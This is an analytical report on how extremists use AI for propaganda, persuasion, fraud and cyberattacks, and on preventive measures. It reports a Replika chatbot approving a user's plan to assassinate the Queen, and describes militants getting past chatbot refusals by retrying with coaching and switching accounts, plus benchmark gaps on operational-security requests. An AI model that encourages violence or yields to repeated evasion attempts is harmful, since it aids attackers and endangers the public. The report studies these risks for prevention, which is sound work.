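Baele and Brace identify two ways in which using AI for propaganda could damage a group. The first, which they call a legitimacy hazard, is that a cleric or ideologue who secretly publishes machine-written work may lose authority if people find out. The second, authenticity depletion, is more gradual. A group that relies too much on synthetic material comes to seem inauthentic, even if it never claimed special authority. The two threaten different groups, though some sceptics find them hard to tell apart. Religious movements have more to fear from exposure, while an anonymous forum that floods itself with generated posts mainly risks losing its members' interest.

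Baele and Brace predict that groups will use AI for minor material and keep people in charge of doctrine and poetry. A group in decline may accept more risk.

The evidence only partly supports this. Islamic State supporters argued over whether they could use tools trained on unbelievers' data, and they later blurred the AI presenter's face, apparently because of the religious prohibition on creating lifelike beings. Posts on al-Qaeda-linked channels called relying on AI for religious research a sign of ignorance. Yet the magazine article that declared AI a religious duty contained a passage that detection software flagged as entirely AI-written. Other jihadists reportedly mocked the article's ruling, but the published accounts do not mention anyone objecting to how it was written. No study has measured whether a group lost support by using AI.

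### Moderation and attention

Moderation hindered extremists' propaganda before AI. Platforms' automated systems recognize known material more easily than new material, and AI makes new material easy to produce. AI also helps police and platforms, because image-recognition models let them sort through far more extremist pictures than people could.

Over six months, ISD's researchers found 150 TikTok videos, from 71 accounts, that used AI to celebrate jihadist attackers and ideologues. They call the genre "Slop Jihad". The videos put killers into popular formats such as dance clips, or show them among the crowd at a football match. On 2 September 2026, 42 of the accounts were still active. By 8 September, when ISD published its findings, all of them were gone. TikTok could evidently remove the accounts once it knew about them, but by then people had viewed the videos more than 5.4 million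 times.

That is about 36,000 views per video, but views varied widely. Between June and August, one account posted 25 cartoon versions of official Islamic State propaganda, which drew just over 137,000 views in total, or about 5,500 each. A single video of two mass murderers from opposing camps sitting side by side in a stadium had 187,000. The comparison is rough because the videos had been online for different lengths of time, but the material closest to the group's own message seems to have attracted much less interest than the joke videos.

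Many of the people who made and shared these videos were not Islamic State supporters either. ISD divides them into committed jihadists, fans of mass killers who particularly admire attacks on Christians, and trolls who want attention. It found that the young producers ignored the groups' own guidance on using AI responsibly. The Islamic State gets publicity from them but does not control what they say.

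The economist Herbert Simon observed in 1971 that abundant information makes attention scarce. Sceptics argue that this applies to terrorist propaganda, because everyone else can now produce more content too, so each item has more competition. Suppose 10,000 sympathisers each watch ten videos a month. If supporters make 100 videos, each video gets 1,000 views on average. If AI lets them make 1,000, each gets 100, and total views stay at 100,000.

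More content helps only if it reaches new people or holds existing viewers for longer, and recommendation systems can make that happen. After ISD's researchers watched five of the videos, TikTok began recommending similar ones without further searches. A larger and more varied supply gives these systems more chances to find something a particular viewer will watch. The attention argument is therefore convincing for material that only committed supporters would look for, but weaker for short videos that an algorithm recommends to strangers.

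AI can also make a group seem to have more supporters than it does. In 2022 the AI engineer Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from 4chan's politics board and let it post there automatically. It made tens of thousands of posts, and users took a long time to work out why their forum had become so busy. Kilcher was not trying to recruit anyone, but an extremist could use the same method to make a nearly empty forum look popular. Psychologists have found that people who often see extreme views tend to overestimate how many others hold them.

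### How far AI changes people's minds

Several large experiments have measured whether conversations with AI change political opinions. In the largest, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations shifted opinions. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructing it to use a particular strategy, such as giving plenty of information, made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

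In a *Nature* study published the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters talk with chatbots about candidates before national elections. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around ten points.

Broekaert and Clarke consider it highly likely that the Islamic State will use AI for microtargeting, which means sending messages designed for a very narrow audience. They cite studies that found it effective in politics. If Hackenburg and colleagues are right, personal tailoring adds little, though AI might still help an extremist group find the few people worth trying to recruit.

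The experiments measured changes in opinion, which fall far short of recruitment. Participants were paid to have a conversation lasting minutes, mostly about ordinary policy questions or candidates whom millions already supported. Joining a violent group, unlike agreeing a little more with a tax proposal, can mean losing one's family, freedom or life, and most people find such a group's aims repellent. Researchers who study radicalization generally describe it as a social process in which technology plays a supporting part. However, an extremist would have much longer than a few minutes and would choose people who were already angry or lonely. The experiments did not measure how much difference these advantages would make.

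### Chatbots as companions

Some people talk to the same chatbot for weeks and come to treat it as a friend or lover. The tendency to see human qualities in a program is called the ELIZA effect, after a 1960s MIT chatbot.

On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He said he wanted revenge for the massacre of Indians by British colonial forces at Amritsar in 1919. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a chatbot girlfriend he created on the companion app Replika. ICCT's *The Radicalization (and Counter-radicalization) Potential of Artificial Intelligence* quotes some of these messages. When Chail wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, the chatbot replied, "That's very wise". When he asked whether he would be able to do it, the chatbot said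 he would.

The ICCT analysis describes the chatbot's role in the case as pivotal, but the quoted messages are good evidence only that it encouraged Chail. He told the chatbot about his plan and it approved, as companion apps tend to do with whatever their users want. The messages do not show that the chatbot gave him the idea or that he would have stayed at home without it. Chail also had mental health problems and imagined himself as a Sith, one of the villains of the Star Wars films. No extremist group helped design Sarai.

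Hall, Britain's reviewer of terrorism legislation, worries that somebody could deliberately build a chatbot to radicalize people, though he writes that he knows of none designed for terrorist radicalization. He found this the most difficult to deal with of the seven kinds of terrorist harm from generative AI in his 2025 report, mainly for legal reasons. If a chatbot encourages terrorism in a private conversation with one user, prosecutors have almost nobody to charge under British law, because the chatbot is not a person and its maker does not know in advance what it will say. Hall suggests considering a new offence of making or supplying a program specifically designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality.

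Hall had tried out the idea on Character.ai, where users create chatbots with invented personalities. One that posed as a senior Islamic State commander praised the group and tried to recruit him. Its creator seems to have made it as a joke or a provocation.

Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, takes the danger seriously but disputes Hall's claim that the popularity of sex chatbots is a warning about terrorist ones. Allen argues that romance with a machine is a separate phenomenon and is weak evidence about terrorism. He finds better evidence in crime. Fraudsters and hackers already have chatbots built for their purposes, and a man in Massachusetts made three that impersonated a woman he was stalking and gave strangers her real identity and whereabouts. A capable group could therefore easily make an extremist chatbot.

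Finding users for the chatbot would be harder, because people would have to look for it and keep talking to it, at least until such programs can approach strangers in large numbers. Allen tried a Character.ai chatbot modelled on the fascist philosopher Julius Evola, and it recommended an Australian neo-Nazi organization as a place to start. Another chatbot, named after the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, produced nonsense about being a thermal camera from the future.

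By December 2025 Allen could list several attacks and plots in which extremists had used AI for planning, but he knew of only one confirmed case, Chail's, in which a chatbot had helped to radicalize somebody towards political violence. A case before the French courts may prove to be another. Planning and radicalization are not always easy to distinguish. When police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathizer in April 2025, they found ChatGPT logs full of violent fantasies, along with questions about explosives, but no imminent plot.

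There has been one confirmed case in four years, during which hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots, so this path to violence is probably rare. It may also be hard to detect, because investigators can read a suspect's messages but seldom know what the person would have believed without them.

### Talking people out of extreme beliefs

The same patience and command of detail can also weaken belief in conspiracy theories. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. Some then had a short conversation with GPT-4, which answered those reasons with evidence. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A control group, who discussed an unrelated topic with the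 chatbot, showed no comparable change.

Conspiracy theories are common in extremist movements, but believing one does not make a person violent. The participants had also agreed to talk to a chatbot that would disagree with them, which an extremist may refuse to do. Mainstream chatbots have an advantage here because people already use them for other things, so a troubled user may encounter a counterargument without looking for one.

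The ICCT analysis goes further and proposes using AI to design messages for people at risk, testing them first on chatbots trained to respond like extremists so that a bad message harms nobody. Such a test would be cheap, but a message that changes a simulated extremist's answers may not influence a real one. A more modest scheme is closer to use. In April 2026 the start-up ThroughLine announced a service for OpenAI that would offer human and chatbot support to users who show signs of radicalization.

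### From sympathy to violence

Broekaert and Clarke find little evidence so far that AI propaganda has increased the Islamic State's audience, recruitment or violence. People did watch the TikTok videos, but nobody knows how many of them were new to jihadist material or went on to support the group.

An organization with members must also contact and vet the people it persuades. The Islamic State has long used automated accounts on the messaging app Telegram to connect people with the movement at less risk to its operatives, and better chatbots could take over more of that work. Recruiters would still have to decide whether to trust each applicant, and more applicants would mean more possible informants to check.

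Lone attackers skip this stage because they don't need anyone's permission to act in a group's name. For a movement that depends on them, propaganda is almost an operational tool, and a few more attackers would matter a great deal. But a bigger audience doesn't produce proportionally more attackers. Suppose propaganda reaches a million people and one in 100,000 turns violent, resulting in ten attackers. If AI doubles the audience by adding casual viewers who are a tenth as likely to turn violent, there would be eleven attackers. If AI instead makes the original audience a fifth more likely to turn violent, there would be twelve.

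The casual viewers may not be as harmless as this implies. United Nations monitors have found some evidence that ideology matters less in recruiting the very young, and that violence itself can attract them. A video that makes a massacre look funny without mentioning doctrine might work on a 14-year-old who would be unmoved by a magazine article.

Propaganda is the best documented use of AI by extremists and probably the most common, though it stands out partly because it is made to be seen. The case that it is also the most important use is much weaker, because AI has helped most with producing propaganda, which established groups could already do. Help with weapons and tactics is likely to matter more to an insurgent army short of technical skill. Among isolated individuals, the most worrying use is a long private conversation with a chatbot that can offer both encouragement and practical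 advice.

Hall suspects that AI's greatest effect may eventually come from spreading conspiracy theories and hostility between religious or racial groups, which terrorism law does not cover. Some of the resulting violence could amount to terrorism, but no recruiter would be involved, and investigators would struggle to trace an attack to any particular piece of content.

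## Money and cyberattacks

Like propaganda, online fraud and hacking take place almost entirely on a computer. An AI agent can therefore do some of the work itself as well as advise a group's members, whereas a chatbot can only explain physical work that a person still has to do. In principle, this makes money and cyberattacks two of the areas where AI could help militants most. So far, though, the evidence that AI is changing fraud and hacking comes from criminals and from attackers whom nobody has publicly identified.

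### How groups pay for themselves

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025) draws on answers from 82 delegations and a consultation with 842 companies, charities, researchers and others. It finds that terrorists' sources of money vary with the kind of actor and the place.

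| Kind of actor | Main sources of money | Why they are hard to cut off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups that hold territory | Taxes and extortion, natural resources, kidnapping, smuggling | Much of the money never enters a bank |
| International networks | Donations from many countries, income from regional affiliates | Money crosses borders through several regional hubs |
| Racially or ethnically motivated groups | Often lawful, open fundraising | Governments do not always list them as terrorists |
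| Small cells and lone actors | Wages, benefits, family, petty crime | The sums are small and look ordinary |

Some groups also receive money from states. Most terrorist money still moves as cash or through informal brokers, although groups increasingly combine these with digital payments.

Lack of money is seldom the bottleneck for a small cell or a lone actor, because their plans cost little. In a Serbian case that ended in convictions in 2019, two members of a group raised €1,900 to buy supplies for a journey to Syria. Insurgent armies need far more, but they can collect taxes because they have armed men where people live and trade, and software cannot replace those men. Clandestine networks have more reason to want a new source of income, since they must support members and buy equipment without territory to tax.

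### Fraud in practice and in forecasts

Terrorists were committing fraud long before generative AI. FATF lists small-scale fraud among the ways lone actors pay for attacks. It also repeats a Canadian report that Hezbollah extorted people in Canada into fraudulently buying luxury cars and shipping them to Lebanon. In 2021 Germany banned Ansaar International, a charity that collected donations for humanitarian projects and, according to the German authorities, supported groups including al-Shabaab. AI appears in none of these accounts, and the German case predates ChatGPT.

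Fake and stolen identity documents have already turned up in many parts of the financial system. FATF warns governments to watch for better forgeries made with AI, but it describes no case of terrorists using them. It also expects terrorists to earn more from online fraud as such fraud becomes more common generally. The source it cites for this forecast dates from January 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so the forecast is weak evidence about generative AI.

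Byman and Subrahmanian expect a larger effect. In their CSIS report, they argue that AI will help terrorist financing mainly by making deception more convincing, for instance in appeals from fake charities. They point out that many groups need money more urgently than exotic weapons. But they think financial surveillance is improving and that most groups lack the technical skill, discipline and specialists of criminal organizations that exist only to make money. They give no example of a terrorist group raising money through AI-assisted fraud either.

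The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that there are none. FATF found that 69 percent of the jurisdictions it assessed had major or structural weaknesses in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people for financing terrorism. Police may also solve a fraud without learning what the money was for.

Criminals are a useful comparison to extremists because they have more practice at fraud and a stronger motive to improve. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied nearly 98,000 AI-related discussion threads started on cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025. They analysed the whole collection by computer and read about 3,200 threads closely. Forum members used AI mostly for get-rich-quick schemes, low-level fraud and websites that earn advertising revenue. These activities bring in little per attempt, so people had automated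 them heavily before chatbots existed.

AI did not make most of these people rich. The schemes still took a lot of human work, and returns fell as more people tried them. Some romance fraudsters complained that potential victims now preferred to talk to chatbots. In a later sample that ran to July 2026, Hughes and colleagues often found people who announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that they could not make money from it. Professional fraud groups may do better without appearing in these samples, because they have little reason to discuss their methods on forums that anyone can join. A militant group would probably resemble the struggling amateurs more than the professionals.

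Fraud also creates victims, who may go to the police, and investigations of ordinary crimes have exposed terrorist plots before. A small cell that turned to fraud would increase its risk of detection for money it might not need. The trade-off looks better for a network whose fundraisers and fighters live in different countries, because an arrest for fraud would not necessarily expose a planned attack.

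### Why terrorists have not carried out destructive cyberattacks

As of May 2026, researchers could not confidently attribute any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organization. In April 2015, a group calling itself the CyberCaliphate claimed an attack that took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air, but investigators later suspected Russian hackers.

Extremists have also benefited from hacking that was not destructive. In 2015 a hacker from Kosovo stole the personal details of about 1,300 American military and government staff and gave them to the Islamic State, which published the details as a threat. The theft damaged no machinery and injured nobody, but it could have helped an attacker find a victim.

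Analysts usually say that extremist groups have not carried out destructive cyberattacks because they lack the skill or motive, or because such attacks are less dramatic than physical ones.

The skill explanation is that causing serious damage takes specialists whom militant groups struggle to recruit and keep. This is probably true of attacks on power stations or hospitals, but it is less convincing for simple disruption. Criminals have sold hacking as a service for years, so a group with some money and little technical skill could have bought a minor attack long before chatbots existed. However, these services exist to make a profit, and a group that could buy one could not necessarily buy the expertise to wreck a power grid.

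Another explanation is a lack of motive. Most groups are cautious about new methods, and guns and bombs already serve their purposes, so a leader would need a good reason to assign scarce people to computer work instead.

The last explanation is that terrorism is meant to frighten people, and a computer failure, unlike a bomb, may look like a fault rather than an attack. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that outages disrupted Microsoft platforms and several American federal agencies in autumn 2026, and that officials attributed most of them to technical problems. Terrorists who caused such an outage would have to convince the public that it was deliberate and that they were responsible.

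These explanations depend on one another. Cyberattacks lack drama partly because unskilled groups can carry out only minor ones. An attack that left a city without power for a week in winter would frighten people as much as many bombings do. If AI ever made such an attack possible for militants, they would also have more reason to try it.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

In early November 2026, British officials had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the large number of software flaws that AI was helping to uncover. But the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected one soon, Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). He worried that attackers could now use AI to find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale, though he did not think AI had created new kinds of attack.

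Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the change largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC expects AI-enabled attacks to keep growing, partly because defenders cannot yet use the technology as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

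The FBI issued the American warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), on 5 December. The notice concerns existing AI. Under a presidential order, American agencies now call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The FBI reported that since at least October, attackers had used AI against organizations around the world in several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement. It described a broader shift towards largely automated attacks, in which AI helps at several stages of a break-in, up to the theft of data.

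None of these warnings attributes an attack to an extremist group. The FBI referred only to "threat actors", and Skinner notes that the bureau named no person or group responsible and announced no arrests.

This silence does not rule out extremists, because investigators may not know who the attackers are or may not want to reveal it. But it is fairly good evidence against a campaign of cyberterrorism, because terrorists who want to spread fear normally claim their attacks, and sometimes claim other people's. It is much weaker evidence against theft, since a group that stole money or personal data would have good reason to keep quiet.

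### Whether lack of skill still explains it

AI tools might relieve militant groups' shortage of skill even if, as the NCSC believes, they give a typical attacker no new capability. A typical attacker already knows how to break into computers, and most militant groups have few people who do. A tool that only saves an experienced criminal time might therefore give a group without hackers an ability it had never had.

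Hughes and colleagues looked for this effect among criminals and found little. AI mostly helped people who could already program, because they knew what to ask for and noticed when the answer was wrong. Beginners generally got more from ready-made tools. Forum members complained that ways around the safeguards of commercial models were getting harder to find and often stopped working within a week. In Boko Haram, too, the people who asked the technical questions were often already specialists.

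The study also suggests that a beginner may need more than a patient AI teacher. Many newcomers to the forums wanted company and a place in a hacker community as much as they wanted knowledge. An extremist who wants only the skill may not need that community, but would go without the help and criticism that members give one another.

The forum data end on 10 July 2026, about two months before the rise that the NCSC described began. By July, forum members had widely adopted AI coding assistants, but beginners still complained that they could not get useful results. AI agents may have improved enough over the summer to change this. Or the autumn attacks may have come from skilled people who don't post on open forums.

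Determining whether AI has lowered the skill barrier to cyberattacks requires knowing who the attackers are, not just how many attacks occur. Suppose 1,000 experienced attackers each carry out ten attacks a year. The total would double from 10,000 to 20,000 if AI let each of them carry out twenty, or if it enabled another 1,000 people, who previously could not attack at all, to carry out ten each. Only the second case would show that AI had lowered the skill barrier.

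The rise therefore weakens the skill explanation somewhat for ordinary break-ins and theft, and much less for destructive attacks. To cause lasting physical damage, an attacker needs both access to a computer and an understanding of the equipment it controls. Neither agency's description of the autumn attacks mentions such damage.

That could change quickly. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. In December the agency published a further warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Both warnings are about attackers in general, and states and criminals are better placed than militants to use the new capability first.

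A state could also supply the skills a militant group lacks. Byman and Subrahmanian think Iran might use AI to help allied groups with hacking, propaganda and finding weak points. They expect such help to stay limited, because a sponsor wants to avoid a direct war with a stronger enemy and may not want its allies to gain abilities it cannot control. After a destructive attack, investigators would struggle to tell whether the group or the state had carried it out.

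Better tools do not give a group a reason to use them. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. If capable hacking agents become cheap and easy to use in the next few years, and extremists still do not attempt destructive attacks, lack of interest will look like a better explanation than lack of skill.

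## Where prevention would matter most

Preventive measures help most when they keep a group's bottleneck in place. A chatbot's refusal to write slogans barely hinders an insurgent army, but its refusal to explain a captured weapon may leave the army waiting for a trainer. Many of the proposals published in 2026 concern AI models. Programmes that help fighters leave armed groups and controls on materials may matter as much, because software cannot supply a loyal member or a chemical.

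### Safeguards against trained users

The CT-AI benchmark put each question to a model once, but according to HSToday, users in Boko Haram's AI units went back to their trainers after a refusal. They also switched accounts when a provider blocked an account or it became risky to use, HSToday reports. Juelich wants AI companies to make sure their safeguards hold against people who share methods, receive coaching and try again after a refusal.

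Some invented numbers show why persistence matters. Suppose a model refuses either 95 or 99 percent of harmful requests, and every attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is then:

| Refusal rate | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 14% | 40% | 92% |
| 99% | 3% | 10% | 39% |

A nervous teenager might give up after three attempts, while a trained unit could make fifty. The better model cuts the teenager's chance of success to about a fifth of what it was, but the unit's only to a little under half. Even with the weaker model, the company could reduce the unit's chance about as much by recognising that the unit's accounts belong together and closing them all after ten attempts. Using the better model and closing the accounts would bring the unit's chance down to 10 percent. In reality a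 unit learns from each refusal, which makes stopping it early more valuable.

Linking accounts is intrusive because a company has to compare its users' payments, devices and conversations. The company will also make mistakes, since people who share a laptop or an internet connection in a school or a refugee camp can look like a coordinated group. Juelich's interviews are good evidence that organised misuse happened, but nobody has published evidence that linking accounts would stop it. A group that still has human trainers would also lose less from a refusal than a small cell with nobody else to ask.

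In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, argues that AI companies should focus more on conventional weapons. He proposes that they hire specialists in such weapons and tighten safeguards on translating technical manuals and designing replacement parts. These safeguards would directly limit how much AI could help Boko Haram overcome its difficulty with captured equipment. They would also hinder soldiers, mine-clearance teams and museum curators, who have ordinary reasons to ask the same questions.

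Brobst argues that easier access to public information makes people more likely to use it. He compares the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, with the much less deadly 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. But by his own account the Oklahoma City attackers also had military training and had to obtain a large quantity of materials, so his example supports controls on materials at least as strongly as controls on information.

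### Testing for terrorist misuse before release

Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to treat terrorist and violent extremist misuse as a separate safety category and to test for it before releasing a model. In *Closing the Gap*, Heath (2026) found that the main risk frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do not do this, though OpenAI's lists terrorists among the people who might misuse chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Some companies do test for extremism, and it is mentioned in the system cards (developers' published reports on a model's abilities and safety tests) for GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. None of these cards defines extremism, so outsiders cannot tell whether two companies tested for the same thing.

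The CT-AI models refused most requests about explosives but complied with most requests about operational security. A single score for "harmful requests" could hide such gaps, and a separate category would make them easier to see. Tech Against Terrorism also wants developers to check whether a model changes its answer when a user gives a different reason for asking.

Treating violent extremists as one category may still be too coarse. In *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) compared jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and nihilistic extremists, and found that they use the same AI capabilities in different ways. Safeguards that look for obvious names and slogans miss much of this variation. Czerwinsky and Macdonald recommend tests that reflect each movement's language and symbols, with the results published in system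 cards. Such detail should help most with propaganda, because a question about repairing a machine gun looks much the same whoever asks it.

Adam Hadley argues in his article for the Combating Terrorism Center that safeguards are the part of a model developers can most fairly be held responsible for, because developers can test and improve them between releases. Developers do respond to bad results, but it is less clear how many attacks this prevents, since a plotter who gets no answer may find one elsewhere or not need it.

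Hadley's organization offers to help developers with testing, so it has an interest in its own proposal. But Byman and Subrahmanian reach a similar view in their report for CSIS. They say that developers should have some obligation to build safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and that an independent body should test them. They want that body to work with companies on improvements rather than penalize them. Testing is also cheap compared with most counterterrorism, and developers would bear much of the cost.

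### Sharing information

Boko Haram's members used systems from at least six companies, so a ban by one of them would have left the others available. Companies could warn each other, and some channels for this exist. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, set up a group in early 2026 where members compare signs of emerging threats. The Frontier Model Forum brings together the leading AI developers, but it does not focus on terrorism.

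GIFCT's older system is a shared database of digital fingerprints that lets a platform recognise a terrorist video another platform has already identified. It cannot detect a newly generated video, which has no fingerprint on file, or a private request for advice, which produces no video. Heath therefore proposes a system for sharing patterns of misuse, which GIFCT could run with AI companies and governments. Czerwinsky and Macdonald want researchers and people who work in violence prevention to contribute too, because the small websites where some extremists gather are unlikely to join an industry scheme.

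A company can see what its users ask, while intelligence agencies may know which of those users belong to an armed group. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent American body where vetted staff from companies and government could exchange classified information. It would face considerable legal obstacles. A company that passes on a weapons-related finding may break export control law, so keeping quiet is safer. Competition law makes rivals wary of pooling information. Security clearances take a long time, and only American citizens could get them.

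Hersman and Brobst disagree about what companies should hand over. Hersman would exclude identifiable user logs and keep the center separate from law enforcement, partly so that companies would trust it. Brobst wants companies to work with the police and intelligence agencies to identify accounts used for illicit purposes, even if the conversations broke no company rules. Hersman's version could help several companies recognise a method that a trained unit keeps using, but it would do little to stop a lone actor, because the police need a name before they can visit anyone. Brobst's version would give the police names, including those of many harmless people.

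Hersman would start with biological threats, and the center would prioritize chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though neither proposal has a track record. These priorities are a sensible use of classified information, but the kind of help that Boko Haram's members described would rank near the bottom.

### Controls on chemicals and DNA

A chatbot can tell someone what a project requires but cannot supply it. Explosive precursors are chemicals with ordinary uses that people can also turn into explosives. Since 2021, EU rules have barred the public from buying some of them above set concentrations without a licence from a national authority, and have required sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Britain also places duties on sellers.

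Controls of this kind can stop a purchase or alert the police to it. In 2011 an American supplier reported an order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas, and a jury later convicted him of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction. Months before Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in July 2011, customs officers gave the country's security service a list of people who had bought from a foreign chemical supplier. Breivik was on the list. As at Tumbler Ridge, the warning reached an organization that could have acted on it, but the security service did not follow it up in time.

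The wider evidence is limited. Few of the plots in START's data were discovered while the plotters were trying to acquire the means to carry them out. But the data exclude anyone who gave up because they could not buy what they needed, and they don't measure how fear of discovery damages a project, as it damaged Aum Shinrikyo's weapons work.

Controls on explosive precursors can achieve only so much, because people who cannot get explosives may use a knife or a car instead, though these simpler attacks will often kill fewer people. The controls also burden farmers, hobbyists and small businesses that need the chemicals for other purposes. AI could weaken the controls by helping buyers avoid attention, which makes poor safeguards on AI advice about operational security more serious.

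Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. Many large manufacturers have done this voluntarily for years. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen orders, but a presidential order in May 2025 called for that policy to be revised. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024.

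No known terrorist attack has used a pathogen made from ordered DNA, so nobody can count the attacks that DNA screening has prevented. Tests of the screening have been discouraging. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had filled test orders for pieces of a dangerous virus. That is a strong argument for better and more uniform screening, and a reason not to rely on the screening in place at the time.

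The 2025 laboratory trial did not measure how many of its novices would have got past a careful supplier, because they did not have to find their own materials. Screening also affects only projects that need made-to-order DNA, and it does not stop anyone from using an organism they already have.

### Helping members leave

Defection programmes offer fighters a way to surrender and return to civilian life. They exploit a group's need for people who are willing to stay, which no chatbot can remove. If one of Boko Haram's AI units had ten members, a single defection would remove a tenth of its staff, and the defector might know which accounts the unit used and who paid for them. Leaders who expect defections have more reason to distrust their specialists and restrict access further.

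People who leave a group can also describe what happens inside it. Juelich's study, the best field evidence on a militant group's use of AI, depended on such people. Company records might have shown some of the questions they asked, but not the training sessions, the practice or the deaths.

Communities that receive former fighters live with the results of defection programmes. *Maximising Impact of Defection Programming in the Lake Chad Basin* (2025), a study by the German peace research institute bicc, notes that some communities have begun to recover while armed groups still attack others. It recommends reparations and prioritising community-based approaches. It also found that residents, traditional leaders, officials and international staff held very different views, and it calls for transparent assessments of the programmes' impact.

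As that call shows, little is known about how much these programmes weaken armed groups. The programmes can also seem unjust to victims who see former fighters receive help before they do. They are of little use against lone actors, who have no organization to leave.

### Open-weight models

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a copy without safeguards remains available to anyone who wants to run it unobserved. Byman and Subrahmanian counted 368,944 text-generation models on the hosting site Hugging Face on 26 May 2026, which shows how hard it would be to check every one. The count is a poor measure of danger, because many models on such sites are variants of one another and most are far less capable than the best.

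Open models also have wide benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to a technology company, and a small business can adapt one without training its own. Researchers can examine how a model works, including how its safeguards fail. A ban in one country would take these benefits from law-abiding users, but it would not delete copies people had already downloaded or bind developers abroad.

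Even some of the people most worried about terrorist use do not want a ban. Tech Against Terrorism proposes that developers test models before publishing them, and that governments track the spread of versions without safeguards and treat it as a major national security concern.

Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, similarly wants to restrict how people use models rather than how developers train them. He wants hosting companies to build teams that look for patterns of abuse, as the leading AI developers do. He also wants Congress to make clear that deliberately adapting a model to facilitate violence is evidence of premeditation, and that doing so for a designated foreign terrorist organization is material support for terrorism. The law would not increase the original developer's liability. Fishman discloses that his company sells safety services to AI developers.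 He accepts that these measures would not stop terrorists from running a model on their own machines, though they might slow them down.

Hadley goes a little further and questions whether a developer should release a model that has dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Someone who opposes a general ban could still accept this test, because most open models would pass it. It would matter most for the few models that could give substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon, since nobody can recall a model after it is published.

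The known plots mostly involved ordinary commercial chatbots, so stricter rules for open models would have changed few of them. Such rules could matter more as commercial safeguards improve and determined users turn to open models. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, chemical or biological attack. It makes nine predictions that events could prove wrong, which is more useful than a general warning.

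### Laws and official policy

American policy on AI has concentrated on dangers other than terrorism. According to an October Lawfare analysis, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Tech Against Terrorism said in July that Western governments' pre-release reviews mainly covered cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks and treated terrorism as secondary. A separate presidential memorandum of 5 June gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships with AI companies, including for sharing intelligence. Hersman describes the White House guidance as focused on cyber threats and the partnerships as ad hoc. In December Juelich wrote that the US government was "slowly waking up" to the risk of attacks.

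Congress has so far asked mainly for information. In November 2025 the House passed the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, sponsored by August Pfluger, a Texas Republican. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026), the bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess every year how terrorist organizations' use of generative AI threatens the United States. It would place no duties on AI developers. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported after Pfluger's March 2026 letter that the bill was still in a Senate committee, and Heath described it as a proposal in August.

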